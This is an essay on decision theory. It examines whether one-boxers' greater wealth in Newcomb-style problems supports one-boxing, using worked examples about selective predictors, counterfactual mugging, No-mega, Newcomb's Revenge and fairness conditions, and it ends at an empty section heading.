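In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells objects to stating the argument in terms of expected return. The expected return of an act is just the value EDT gives it, so a causal theorist has no reason to agree that rational agents maximise it. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the proposed explanation is that they choose well.

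Causal theorists explain the difference in winnings by what the predictor offered each group. A typical one-boxer took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available, while a typical two-boxer took $1,000 when the alternative was nothing. According to Wells, this reply comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and Lewis and Joyce endorsed it.

Wells illustrates the reply with a case called Bluecomb. The setup is the usual one, except that the opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a highly reliable observer judged yesterday that the agent has blue eyes, and nothing otherwise. Blue, who has blue eyes, plays every month and takes one box. Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue becomes far richer but wastes $1,000 a month, while Green does as well as anyone in Green's position could. Wells then imagines that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to look for a neural property that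 one-boxers tend to have. He thinks rewarding people for this property is like rewarding them for blue eyes.

Wells acknowledges in a footnote, however, that Bluecomb differs from Newcomb's problem. Agents in Bluecomb know their own eye colour, so taking one box gives them no evidence about the opaque box, and even EDT recommends taking both. In Newcomb's problem, an agent doesn't know what the scan found. Bluecomb therefore shows that wealth can be a misleading sign of rationality, but an evidentialist can deny that it misleads in Newcomb's problem.

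### Two thousand people and one hundred visits

Suppose Omega follows the rule of the visit-only case and assesses 1,000 people who would one-box and 1,000 who would two-box. Suppose also that it visits each group at exactly the expected rate.

| | Would one-box | Would two-box |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People visited | 99 | 1 |
| Wealth of each visited person | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
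| Wealth of each unvisited person | $0 | $0 |
| Total wealth | $99,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Average wealth | $99,000 | $1,001 |

Omega visits 99 of the 1,000 one-boxers but only one of the 1,000 two-boxers, and that one by mistake. One-boxers are therefore about 99 times richer on average, even though the visited two-boxer is the richest of all 2,000 people, with $1,000 more than each visited one-boxer. Everyone Omega doesn't visit has nothing. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, since two-boxers do at least as well as one-boxers among both the visited and the unvisited, but far worse overall.

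The one-boxers came out ahead only because Omega visited more of them. If it had visited 99 people of each kind, the two-boxers would have averaged $99,099 and the one-boxers $99,000. If it had visited one of each, the two-boxers would have averaged $1,001 and the one-boxers $1,000.

A causal theorist takes this to show that one-boxers had better opportunities and made slightly worse use of them. A defender of FDT or UDT will reply that Omega visited people because of what they would do, not by luck, so equalising the visits removes the policy's main effect, which the comparison was supposed to test.

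Selection also makes it harder to blame the poor for their choices. In Newcomb's problem, every two-boxer takes two boxes, but here 999 of the 1,000 "two-boxers" never see a box. They may be poor because of what they would have chosen, but not because of any choice they made at a visit. A survey of only the people Omega visited would find the two-boxer ahead, so the argument that richer people chose better would then favor two-boxing.

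### A game in which everyone gets the same box

Wells thinks that wealth can be evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. In his Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who buy it lose $2,000 on average. Everyone faces the same odds, so the difference reflects their choices.

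Newcomb Coin Toss adds a predictor and a light. After the coin determines what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box or take it for free. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor forecasts that the agent will take it for free, it turns the light on. If the box contains the invoice and it forecasts that the agent will buy, it turns the light off. In the other two cases, it tosses a coin to decide. The agent can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

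The table gives the expected payoffs as an EDT agent would calculate them, assuming a perfect predictor and leaving out the fee.

| What the agent knows | Takes the box for free | Buys the box |
|---|---|---|
| Has not looked at the light | Gains $1,000 | Loses $2,000 |
| The light is on | Gains $2,667 | Gains $3,000 |
| The light is off | Loses $4,000 | Loses $3,667 |

If the light is on and the agent buys, the box must contain the cheque, because the predictor would have turned the light off for a buyer with an invoice. If the agent takes the box for free, it has a one-in-three chance of getting the invoice. An EDT agent therefore prefers to buy when the light is on, and it also prefers to buy when the light is off. The agent can foresee this and wants to avoid it, so it pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free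 whatever it sees, and gains $1,000. Wells shows that a 99% accurate predictor gives the same result.

In this game, an agent's policy affects the light but not the contents of the box. This is message-changing selection, as in XOR blackmail. FDT and UDT agents would also look and take the box for free. Causal theorists can therefore use the game to argue from wealth against EDT, but not against the theories that recommend one-boxing after a visit.

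Wells considers the kind of behaviour those theories recommend only in passing, in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look inside the opaque box or pay not to. With a 90% accurate predictor, an EDT agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look. An agent that looked and still one-boxed would be richer than an EDT or CDT agent. Wells calls such an agent insane and attributes its wealth to its opportunities. But when both boxes are transparent, FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 after seeing that the other box is full, so its defenders will say that Wells has assumed the point in dispute.

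Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his main claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, although they typically have better opportunities too. He also gives a case in which opportunities are equal and followers of CDT end up poorer.

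Another reply is that an EDT agent would do as well as a CDT agent if it could bind itself to skip the fee and take the box for free. Wells answers that the CDT agent in his game can't bind itself either, so the EDT agent's inability to do so can't explain why the CDT agent does better. The same reasoning counts against CDT in Parfit's hitchhiker. A causal theorist might blame a CDT agent's death in the desert on its inability to bind itself to pay, but an FDT agent with the same inability gets a ride. By Wells's standard, the causal theorist can then rely only on the claim that the driver gave the two agents different opportunities.

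### What counts as an opportunity

Ahmed agrees that a fair comparison should control for opportunities, but he disputes the causal theorists' definition of an opportunity. Jack Spencer, reviewing the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem* (2018), quotes two of Ahmed's definitions. An agent has a C-opportunity to get a prize if it gets the prize because of what it does now, or if it would have had a non-negligible chance of getting the prize by acting differently. A proposition is an E-opportunity for a deliberating agent if the agent's confidence in it depends on what the agent currently intends to do.

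In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer facing an empty box has no C-opportunity to get $1,000,000. Among people with the same C-opportunities, two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers. But if the predictor is reliable but imperfect, everyone has the same E-opportunities, and one-boxers are richer on average. Spencer objects that someone could improve another person's E-opportunities by deceiving them. If poor people can't become rich, convincing them that hard work will make them rich gives them an E-opportunity to become rich but no real opportunity.

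In the visit-only case, an agent's E-opportunities change when it learns whether Omega has come. Before then, a visit is an E-opportunity for every agent, because an agent is more confident of a visit if it intends to one-box. Once Omega has arrived, the agent is certain that the box is full, whatever it intends to do. So comparing agents with equal E-opportunities favours one-boxing before the visit and two-boxing after it, as EDT does.

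*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2019) challenges the causal theorists' excuse with an example from the free will debate. Jones votes by pressing M for McCain or O for Obama. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a neural pattern that must occur shortly before any decision to press M. If the pattern occurred, Black would make Jones choose O. It never occurs, so Black doesn't interfere, and Jones presses O for his own reasons. Philosophers who use such examples typically say that Jones still had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

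Ahmed then changes the example so that Black would reprogram the voting machine instead of interfering with Jones. Jones can now press M but still can't record a vote for McCain. In the next version, the machine pays $1,000 for pressing O and nothing for pressing M, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing. Jones presses O and receives $1,000.

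Black has ensured that Jones can't press M without getting $1,000,000. Ahmed argues that because Jones can press M, he has an opportunity to get the million. A causal theorist can answer that the pattern didn't occur, so Jones would have got nothing by pressing M. Ahmed agrees that Jones had no C-opportunity to get the million. But by the same reasoning, Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain in the original example, because Black wasn't interfering. A causal theorist who gives this answer must therefore reject the usual description of Frankfurt cases.

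Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't apply directly to the people Omega passes over. Unlike Jones, who has a button to press, the 999 unvisited two-boxers have no box to take, so it would be odd to tell them they could have won the million by one-boxing. They have a better excuse than Jones, although their policy still has the lower ex ante value.

### Two professors and a great many shocks

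In *Newcomb University*, a short play by Adam Elga, both CDT and EDT lead to behaviour that looks absurd. Professor Causey repeatedly puts his finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it gives a shock to anyone who touches it and a slightly worse shock to anyone who doesn't. If it predicts no touch, it plays a pleasant melody to anyone who touches it and does nothing to anyone who doesn't. Touching is better whatever the outlet predicted, so Causey does it and gets a shock every time. Ms Neutra, a potential donor, walks past the outlets unharmed.

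Later, Professor Evidentia gets ready to shock Neutra with a stun gun for Neutra's own good. A week earlier, a device predicted whether Evidentia would do so. If it predicted that she would refrain, it gave Neutra 20 equally painful shocks that week. Otherwise, it gave Neutra no shocks.

| | Device predicted a shock | Device predicted no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentia shocks Neutra | 1 shock in total | 21 shocks in total |
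| Evidentia refrains | 0 shocks in total | 20 shocks in total |

Evidentia doesn't know what happened last week. Given the device's accuracy, she expects a total of one shock if she fires and 20 if she refrains. Neutra tries to tell her what happened, but Evidentia covers her ears. If she listened, she would see no point in firing, whatever she heard, and the device would probably have predicted that and given Neutra the 20 shocks.

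Elga considers the two situations the same apart from "inessential window dressing". Anyone who condemns Causey because people who touch the outlets get more shocks should also approve of Evidentia, since people in Neutra's position suffer fewer shocks when she fires. Yet some temptation remains to call both professors irrational. Elga suspects that readers half believe the outlets are ordinary and the predictor is an ordinary smoke detector. If the professors took such doubts seriously enough, their own theories would require them to stop. He concludes that a defender of either theory must explain why the intuitions against it are mistaken.

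The appeal of one-boxers' wealth should be treated with caution because it may depend on the value of a good reputation, which the visit-only case excludes. In ordinary life, people who keep agreements attract offers partly because they have a reputation for keeping them. A CDT agent can value such a reputation too, since keeping an agreement now may cause future offers. Readers who assume that reputation also matters in the visit-only case may approve of one-boxing for that reason.

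### Which people to compare

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz argues that comparisons of wealth are relevant only if the people compared face the same choice. He imagines holding a dinner where people who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT endorsers eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT.

Causal theorists, evidentialists and defenders of FDT disagree about what makes two choices the same. Schwarz holds fixed everything relevant outside the agent's control, including what is in the opaque box. Ahmed holds fixed the agent's information. Defenders of FDT count people as facing the same problem even if they see different things. After Omega's visits, Schwarz and Ahmed would compare the 99 visited one-boxers with the one visited two-boxer, while a defender of FDT would compare all 1,000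 with all 1,000. Schwarz admits he can't justify his method without begging the question, and thinks the others can't justify theirs either.

Evidentialists don't always favour comparing totals. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before an agent bets, a perfect predictor announces whether the agent's bet will win. Among people told they will win, Red Sox bettors gain $2 and Yankees bettors gain $1. Among people told they will lose, Red Sox bettors lose $1 and Yankees bettors lose $2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox after either announcement, yet people who always bet on the Red Sox lose an average of 70 cents a game, while those who always bet on the Yankees gain 70 cents. To defend EDT here, an evidentialist has to compare bettors who heard the same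 announcement and disregard the totals.

When the predictor picks its players, the average wealth of everyone it assesses estimates a policy's ex ante value. Causal theorists don't dispute that this average can show which policy is better to have before the forecast. But it can show what a visited agent should do only if the comparison should include agents who weren't visited. Whether it should is the original dispute about ex ante value, so the wealth figures can't settle it.

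Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* explores whether causal theorists can connect rationality to wealth in another way. In its dialogue, a two-boxer called Chloe proposes judging people by the wealth their choices create rather than by how much they end up with. In Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxers have an average of $901,000 available and leave $1,000, while two-boxers have an average of $101,000 available and take it all. By the same measure, the 1,000 one-boxers whom Omega assessed had an average of $99,099 available and left $99, while the two-boxers had $1,001 and left nothing.

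This standard has awkward results in other cases. Suppose envelope Y contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take Y and nothing otherwise. The predictor is again 90% accurate. People who take X get an average of $10, when they could have had $20 from Y. People who take Y get $20, when X would have given them an average of $90. Chloe recommends X because it wastes $10 on average, while Y wastes $70. She therefore has to accept predictably ending up with less money, even though she could always have taken the $20.

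Wealth is better evidence of good choices when people have equal opportunities by both of Ahmed's definitions. In Spencer's Frustrating Boxes, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor predicted that the agent would take one box, the other contains $100. If it predicted that the agent would take the envelope, a coin toss determined which box contains the $100. An agent who thinks the $100 is equally likely to be in either box values each box at $50, so CDT recommends taking a box. People who do so almost always get nothing. Unlike in the visit-only case, causal theorists can't blame this on worse opportunities, because one box always contains $100 and the envelope always contains $40.

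Oesterheld and Conitzer think a theory looks even worse if it leads agents to give up money they could have kept by walking away. A two-boxer whom Omega ignores loses no money this way. But suppose a seller offers two boxes at $1 each and has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. If she is right 75% of the time, anyone who buys a box loses 25 cents on average. A CDT agent will still buy one, because whatever it believes about her prediction, it will expect to gain at least 50 cents from one of the boxes. A seller who could recognise CDT agents could profit by seeking them out, so they would receive more offers than anyone else and become poorer as a result.

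## Which predictors an agent should expect to meet

So far, the agent has known which predictor it is dealing with, but an agent that chooses a policy in advance usually doesn't. A policy that brings one predictor with a million dollars may keep another away, so its expected value depends on how likely the agent is to meet each predictor.

Counterfactual mugging is a useful starting point because the agent's policy doesn't affect whom Omega asks for money. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), the source of the case that Dai retold, Omega asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000 to agents it predicts would have paid the $100. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, and refusing earns nothing.

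Nesov removes the ordinary reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it can't have signed a contract that would fine it $1,000 for refusing. Omega will never return. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the coin lands tails in nearly every branch, so the agent can't justify paying by assuming that copies of it elsewhere are collecting the $10,000.

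If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers play, Omega asks about 500 of each for money, so being asked is not evidence of an agent's policy. Among the agents Omega doesn't ask, payers receive $10,000 and refusers receive nothing. The formula for the visit-only case can't represent this difference, because it assumes that policy doesn't affect the payoff of an agent without a visit.

Counterfactual mugging drops the premise that Omega chooses whom to approach by predicting what they would do, but keeps the premise that agents should judge policies by their ex ante value. An agent's willingness to hand over the $100 therefore doesn't affect whether Omega approaches them.

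One reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday version. A company sells lottery tickets for $100 each, with a prize of $10,000, and only two tickets are left when its van reaches your house. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Another reader thought you would owe Bob the $100. But you also have a friendship with Bob to maintain, and you may want him to do the same again. Unlike Omega, Bob might also have given you the winnings even if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him. The intuition that you should repay Bob is therefore weak support for paying Omega.

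### No-mega

A reader called Caspian replied to Nesov by describing a being called No-mega, which predicts whether the agent would have paid if it had met Omega instead and been asked for the $100. No-mega offers the agent no choice. It pays $10,000 to agents who would have refused and nothing to agents who would have paid.

Suppose the agent will meet exactly one of the two, No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better if p is below 99/299, or about 0.33.

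| Chance of No-mega | Value of paying Omega | Value of refusing Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,950 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $4,455 | $1,000 |
| 0.33 | $3,317 | $3,300 |
| 0.5 | $2,475 | $5,000 |

Omega has to be about twice as likely as No-mega for paying to be worthwhile, because Omega pays out only when the coin lands heads, while No-mega pays a refuser every time. An agent that considers them equally likely should refuse.

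Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the result depends on what No-mega predicts. If it predicts what he would do knowing about No-mega, he can refuse Omega and collect the $10,000. If it predicts what he would do without that knowledge, he would pay Omega and get nothing from No-mega. Caspian's description is closer to the second case, since No-mega considers an agent that has never met it. But an agent can suspect that such beings exist without having met one, and its policy for meeting Omega can reflect that suspicion.

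### Whether meeting Omega settles the question

Another reader argued that No-mega becomes irrelevant once Omega has appeared, because the chance that Omega exists is then about 1 and the chance of No-mega is almost zero. This argument supports paying only if the agent updates on Omega's arrival but not on the coin. An agent that updates on both will conclude that it has missed the $10,000 and keep its $100.

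A critic of UDT in the same discussion posed this as a dilemma. If an agent uses the probabilities it had before it met anyone, it must still take No-mega into account. If it uses its current probabilities, paying loses money.

No-mega remains a problem even though, as defenders replied, an updateless agent can behave differently in different circumstances. Taking an umbrella when it rains changes nothing on dry days, but the agent's response to Omega changes what it receives from No-mega, because No-mega predicts that response. One participant accepted this and concluded that the usual explanations of why a UDT agent pays are incomplete, because the answer depends on p.

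An updateless agent can therefore use Omega's arrival to tell which part of its policy applies, but not to reduce the weight it gives No-mega. It should pay only if it considered Omega sufficiently more likely than No-mega before either appeared.

Discussions of counterfactual mugging usually avoid the problem by assuming the agent starts out knowing the rules of Omega's game but not how the coin landed. No-mega then has a probability of zero, and paying is better. The argument for this convention is that without it, almost any thought experiment could come out either way, because someone could always add a being that pays $50,000 for the opposite choice. But nothing in UDT explains why the agent should forget the coin and remember Omega. The convention makes it possible to compare theories on a single problem, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do in a world that may contain both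 beings.

A different defence is that No-mega is less probable because it is more complicated. A description of No-mega has to include Omega's game as well as No-mega's response to it. Under a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express, each extra bit of description halves the probability. With one extra bit, p would be one third and refusing would still be worth $33 more than paying. With two extra bits, p would be one fifth, and paying would be worth $3,960 and refusing $2,000. With 100 extra bits, No-mega would have almost no effect on the comparison.

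This helps against No-mega as Caspian described it, but a being could reward refusers without having heard of Omega. For example, it might pay $10,000 to anyone who would never give money to a stranger for nothing. That rule is no more complicated than Omega's, and may be simpler.

Perhaps these beings cancel out, since for every being that rewards refusers there could be another, equally probable, that pays the same amount to payers. Any chance of meeting Omega, however small, would then favor paying. But the less probable Omega is, the more precise the cancellation has to be. If the chance of meeting Omega is one in a billion, Omega raises the expected value of paying over refusing by only $4,950 × one billionth. Refuser-rewarding beings would outweigh that if they were more probable than payer-rewarding ones by just half a billionth. Nobody has estimated such probabilities anywhere near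 that accurately.

The same uncertainty applies to whether Omega is what it claims to be. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* changed Omega's demand from $100 to the murder of 15 people. Another objected that anyone who seemed to face this choice would be more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. The first reader could ask us to imagine a world where everyone knows Omega and has seen it keep many such promises. That would answer the objection, but only by supplying the evidence about predictors that the agent in Nesov's story has to assume.

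### Upsilon and Newcomb's Revenge

No-mega is easy to dismiss as a trick because it gives the agent nothing to do. Another LessWrong commenter devised Upsilon, which does offer a choice. Upsilon sets out two boxes as Omega does, but puts $2,000,000 in the opaque one only if it predicts that the agent would one-box with Upsilon and two-box with Omega, so no policy can win the large prize from both.

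Suppose neither predictor makes mistakes and each puts $1,000 in the transparent box. An agent can one-box with Omega and two-box with Upsilon, which gets it $1,000,000 when it meets Omega and $1,000 when it meets Upsilon. Or it can do the reverse, which gets it $1,000 when it meets Omega and $2,000,000 when it meets Upsilon. The second policy is better if more than about a third of the agent's encounters are with Upsilon.

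One response was that a person who one-boxes with Omega knows that Omega exists, while Upsilon judges people on a guess they make without knowing about Upsilon. Another was that for everyone who does well with Upsilon, someone else would do badly with an anti-Upsilon. These are the same two replies made to No-mega, and they face the same difficulties. An agent that evaluates its policy from before the encounter has to assign Upsilon some probability, even while it is facing Omega.

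Schwarz makes a similar point with a simpler case, Newcomb's Revenge. A demon has tried to predict what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expects it would two-box there, and leaves the box empty if she expects it would one-box. The transparent box contains $1,000 as usual.

Everyone, including an FDT agent, should take both boxes in the Revenge, since the choice there has no bearing on the demon's forecast. One reader asked whether an FDT agent could commit to one-boxing in the original problem and two-boxing in the Revenge. Schwarz answered that it could, but that it would still get only $1,000, because the demon bases the reward on the agent's disposition in the original problem.

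| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictors are infallible, one-boxers gain $999,000 more in the original problem, and two-boxers gain $1,000,000 more in the Revenge. If r is the share of encounters with the demon, the two dispositions are equally good when 999,000 × (1 − r) = 1,000,000 × r, so r is about 0.49975. One-boxing is therefore the better disposition if slightly more than half of all encounters are with the original predictor. The break-even point barely changes if both predictors are right only 99% of the time.

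Schwarz thinks the Revenge is no more far-fetched than the original, and that we can't tell which disposition would do better without knowing more about the world.

### Visits as evidence of who is out there

An agent that counts its visitors to find out which predictor is more common will be misled if the predictors choose whom to visit. Suppose Omega follows the rule of the visit-only case and visits 10% of the agents it expects to one-box, while the demon visits 10% of those she expects to two-box in Omega's game. Both assess everyone, are 99% accurate, and always bring a full box.

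A one-boxer has a 9.9% chance of a visit from Omega and a 0.1% chance of a visit from the demon. For a two-boxer, the chances are reversed. Each therefore gets 99 out of 100 visits from the predictor that favours its disposition. The one-boxer will think that predictors usually reward one-boxing, and the two-boxer will think the opposite, although the two predictors are equally common.

The ex ante values are almost the same. Since everyone takes both boxes from the demon, a one-boxer expects 0.099 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $100,001. A two-boxer expects 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $100,100. Two-boxing is ahead by only $99, so one-boxing would be ahead if Omegas were slightly more common than demons.

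To estimate how common the predictors are, an agent has to correct for how they choose whom to visit. A one-boxer that knows both visiting rules can infer that the demon visits it only by mistake, so it should count each of her visits 99 times. An agent that doesn't know the rules would do better to compare its encounters with those of agents of the opposite disposition.

### Ordinary trust

A reader of Schwarz's post argued that we already know vengeful demons are rarer than people who judge our character before trusting us. People often assess someone's character before deciding whether to give that person power over them or make themselves vulnerable. As in Gauthier's argument about bargains, those who would not abuse the trust receive more of it. The reader cited Soares's view that such Newcomb-like problems are everywhere.

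This is the best reason in the exchange for expecting one predictor more than another. It is based on something people can observe, whereas the arguments about No-mega are based on the length of a computer program. If the stakes are equal, it also only has to show that the original kind of encounter is slightly more common than the Revenge.

The analogy is imperfect, because some people, such as a fraudster who wants an accomplice with few scruples, prefer the untrustworthy. Honest dealings are presumably much more common, though nobody has counted. Most of them also resemble Parfit's hitchhiker more than Newcomb's problem, because the trusted person knows they have been trusted before deciding whether to honour that trust. So unless the hitchhiker should pay, these dealings do not support keeping to a policy after a visit.

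Schwarz replied, much as he had about blackmail, that real people care about integrity and the person who trusts them as well as money. CDT may then also recommend honoring that trust, so the frequency of trust in ordinary life is weak evidence that selfish agents often gain from a policy that later requires them to act against their interests.

Stakes matter as well as frequency. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong defence of FDT, imagines a Mini Newcomb game with prizes of $1 and $1,000. In a second game, Bloody Revenge, the prizes are $1 million and $1 billion, and the larger one goes to those who would two-box in Mini Newcomb. One-boxing in Mini Newcomb gains $999 there but forfeits the $1 billion prize in Bloody Revenge. An FDT agent that considered both games possible should therefore two-box in Mini Newcomb unless it thought Bloody Revenge about a million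 times less likely. The commenter concludes that FDT can't solve Mini Newcomb in isolation, because the answer depends on which other problems are possible and how much weight each gets.

### A debtor with two boxes

A predictor's motives can be evidence about its visiting rule. The LessWrong post *Conditional offers and low priors* starts with an email from a supposed Nigerian prince who promises $10 million in return for $1,000. Nobody should pay, because people rarely give away $10 million. The post argues that an agent should be equally suspicious of someone who offers it Newcomb's boxes.

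In its main example, you win a lawsuit against a business rival, and the court orders him to pay you $10,000. He brings the $10,000 in one box, along with a second, opaque box. You may take both, or waive the $10,000 and take only the opaque box. He tells the court, truthfully, that he put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if he believed you would decline the $10,000. Brain scans would reveal any lie. People who take both boxes get $10,000, and people who take only the opaque box get nothing.

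The debtor wants to pay as little as possible, so he makes the offer only to people he expects to take both boxes. His statement about how he fills the box is true, but he never has to fill it. Anyone he expects to one-box gets the ordinary $10,000.

Suppose the debtor's forecasts are right with probability α. A one-boxer receives the ordinary payment with probability α, and with probability 1 − α receives the offer by mistake and leaves with an empty box. One-boxing is therefore worth α × $10,000 on average. A two-boxer gets $10,000 whether or not the debtor makes the offer. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing costs an average of $100. If the debtor is infallible, the policies are equally good, because no one-boxer receives the offer.

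So the example doesn't count against the theories that recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. If the agent knows the debtor's rule and the debtor sometimes makes mistakes, CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend taking both boxes. One reader complained that the post had changed the conditions of Newcomb's problem and, unsurprisingly, got a different result. Another pointed out that the standard problem gives the agent strong reason to believe that one-boxers receive the large payout.

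The example does show that a truthful statement about how the predictor fills the boxes isn't enough. An agent who receives the offer can infer that the opaque box is full in the visit-only case, but empty here. A long record of correct predictions wouldn't help either if everyone in the record took both boxes and found nothing in the opaque one. The agent would need to know that some people had received the offer, taken only the opaque box and left with the million.

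An agent that doesn't know which rule the debtor follows should consider how likely he is to be generous. Suppose a generous debtor makes the offer to everyone and fills the opaque box for those he expects to one-box. If he is 99% accurate, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $20,000, a difference of $970,000. With the miserly debtor, one-boxing loses $100. One-boxing is therefore the better policy if more than about one debtor in 9,700 is generous.

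This threshold is low because the miser rarely makes the offer to a one-boxer. The post's author could reasonably answer that debtors who volunteer an extra million are rarer than even this threshold. One reader doubted that anyone really makes offers like those in such puzzles, and another replied that two philosophers had once played a small counterfactual mugging, with $1 at stake against $100. They presumably played out of interest in the problem, a motive the debtor lacks.

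### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that every decision theory does badly with some predictors. One of their examples is a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to agents she expects to two-box in Newcomb's problem, which is in effect Newcomb's Revenge. Another is a predictor who rewards only agents who follow "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, though nobody would adopt that rule just because it succeeds in this case.

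They respond by restricting the comparison to what they informally call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand. A predictor may reward people for one-boxing but not for the reasoning that led them to do it. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, but Newcomb's Revenge and No-mega are not, because their payoffs depend on what the agent would do in a different problem. The debtor's offer is fair if the agent knows the debtor's rule. An FDT agent takes both boxes in that case, so a fair problem need not favour one-boxers.

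Yudkowsky and Soares point out a gap in the definition. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their example of an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but Fiona always loses, while agents who follow other theories may escape it. It seems right to compare her result with that of a CDT agent in a game that punishes acting like a CDT agent, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to find the matching game in general.

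Schwarz objects that the definition also depends on what "depends" means. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which is outside the agent's control. If "depends" means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. He thinks FDT does best only on a reading designed to suit it. In reply to a reader, he suggested testing theories across a wide range of decision problems without asking how the agent came to face them. On that test, selfish CDT agents would generally do better, though he admitted he couldn't prove his test was the right one.

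*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends the restriction by considering the case without it. It argues that an FDT agent with full information would not be hurt by Newcomb's Revenge. If the agent knew that the demon was making the forecast, its best policy would be to two-box in both problems and collect $1,001,000. The Revenge hurts an FDT agent only if the demon predicts what the agent would do if it wrongly believed it faced the ordinary problem.

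If mistaken beliefs of this kind are allowed, any theory can be made to do badly. Each Revenge has a matching "Newcomb's Apology", in which the predictor rewards agents who would one-box in the original problem, so FDT agents get the extra million. The post proposes giving the Revenge and the Apology equal weight, so that they cancel out and only the fair problems affect the comparison.

Equal weights are a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the world and wants to compare theories, but they are not evidence about which predictors exist. If demons are more common than apologetic predictors, an agent disposed to one-box will be worse off for it, and the demons' unfairness does not reduce the loss.

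Fairness is therefore more useful for judging a theory than for choosing a policy. When an FDT agent loses money to someone who punishes FDT agents, we learn little about FDT. But a policy's ex ante value includes everything likely to happen to an agent that adopts it, fair or not. Anyone who recommends a policy because it will attract a generous predictor also has to count any ungenerous predictors it will attract.

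### Stating the visiting rule

Nesov addressed hidden visiting rules in a discussion of another puzzle, in which Omega brings news of a reality where things turned out differently. One commenter thought the agent should first ask Omega what rules it was following. The news is evidence if Omega picks the other reality at random, but not if Omega visits the agent in every reality and always reports one where the answer is different.

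Nesov replied that any uncertainty about when Omega visits is part of the problem statement. If there were a tricky condition, such as Omega visiting only when the agent's decision would make things worse for the agent, the statement would include it.

This is a sensible way to read thought experiments. Someone who suspects that Omega in Newcomb's problem is really a miserly debtor has changed the problem, just as someone who adds No-mega to counterfactual mugging has. But the same rule applies to visits that favour the agent. Newcomb's problem does not specify whether Omega prefers to visit one-boxers or two-boxers, so a reader has no right to assume either preference. The summoning argument therefore needs its visiting rule as an extra premise.

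Outside thought experiments, nobody tells an agent how a predictor chooses whom to visit. The agent has to infer this from the predictor's motives and from what has happened to other people, including those the predictor passed over. The hitchhiker can do this fairly well because he knows that the driver wants to be paid $1,000, but an agent waiting for Omega has almost no evidence about how Omega chooses.

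## Whether the agent may be inside the prediction

Under a visiting rule, Omega might make its forecast by simulating the agent receiving a visit. An agent that sees Omega and two boxes may then be the simulated one, in which case Omega hasn't visited the real agent yet and the simulated agent's choice will determine whether it does. CDT recommends two-boxing after a visit because the choice comes too late to affect anything except the $1,000. That reasoning doesn't apply to a simulated agent, because its choice can still affect whether Omega visits the real one.

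In his 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this idea to defend one-boxing in the standard problem. He argued that anything able to predict your choice reliably must contain a copy of you. For example, you might take one box if a few words you remember from summer camp have an odd total number of letters, so a predictor would have to know your memories too. You can't show that you are the real one by pinching yourself, because the simulated copy does the same. Aaronson concluded that you should take one box, and that this doesn't require the future to affect the past.

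The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that being a one-boxer helps only until the predictor collects its last data, which is also Burgess's view. Aaronson answered that the problem is strange because the moment before the prediction and the moment of choice are supposed to be identical. At least if the predictor works by simulation, the agent can't tell which of the two moments it is in.

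### The visit-only case with a perfect simulation

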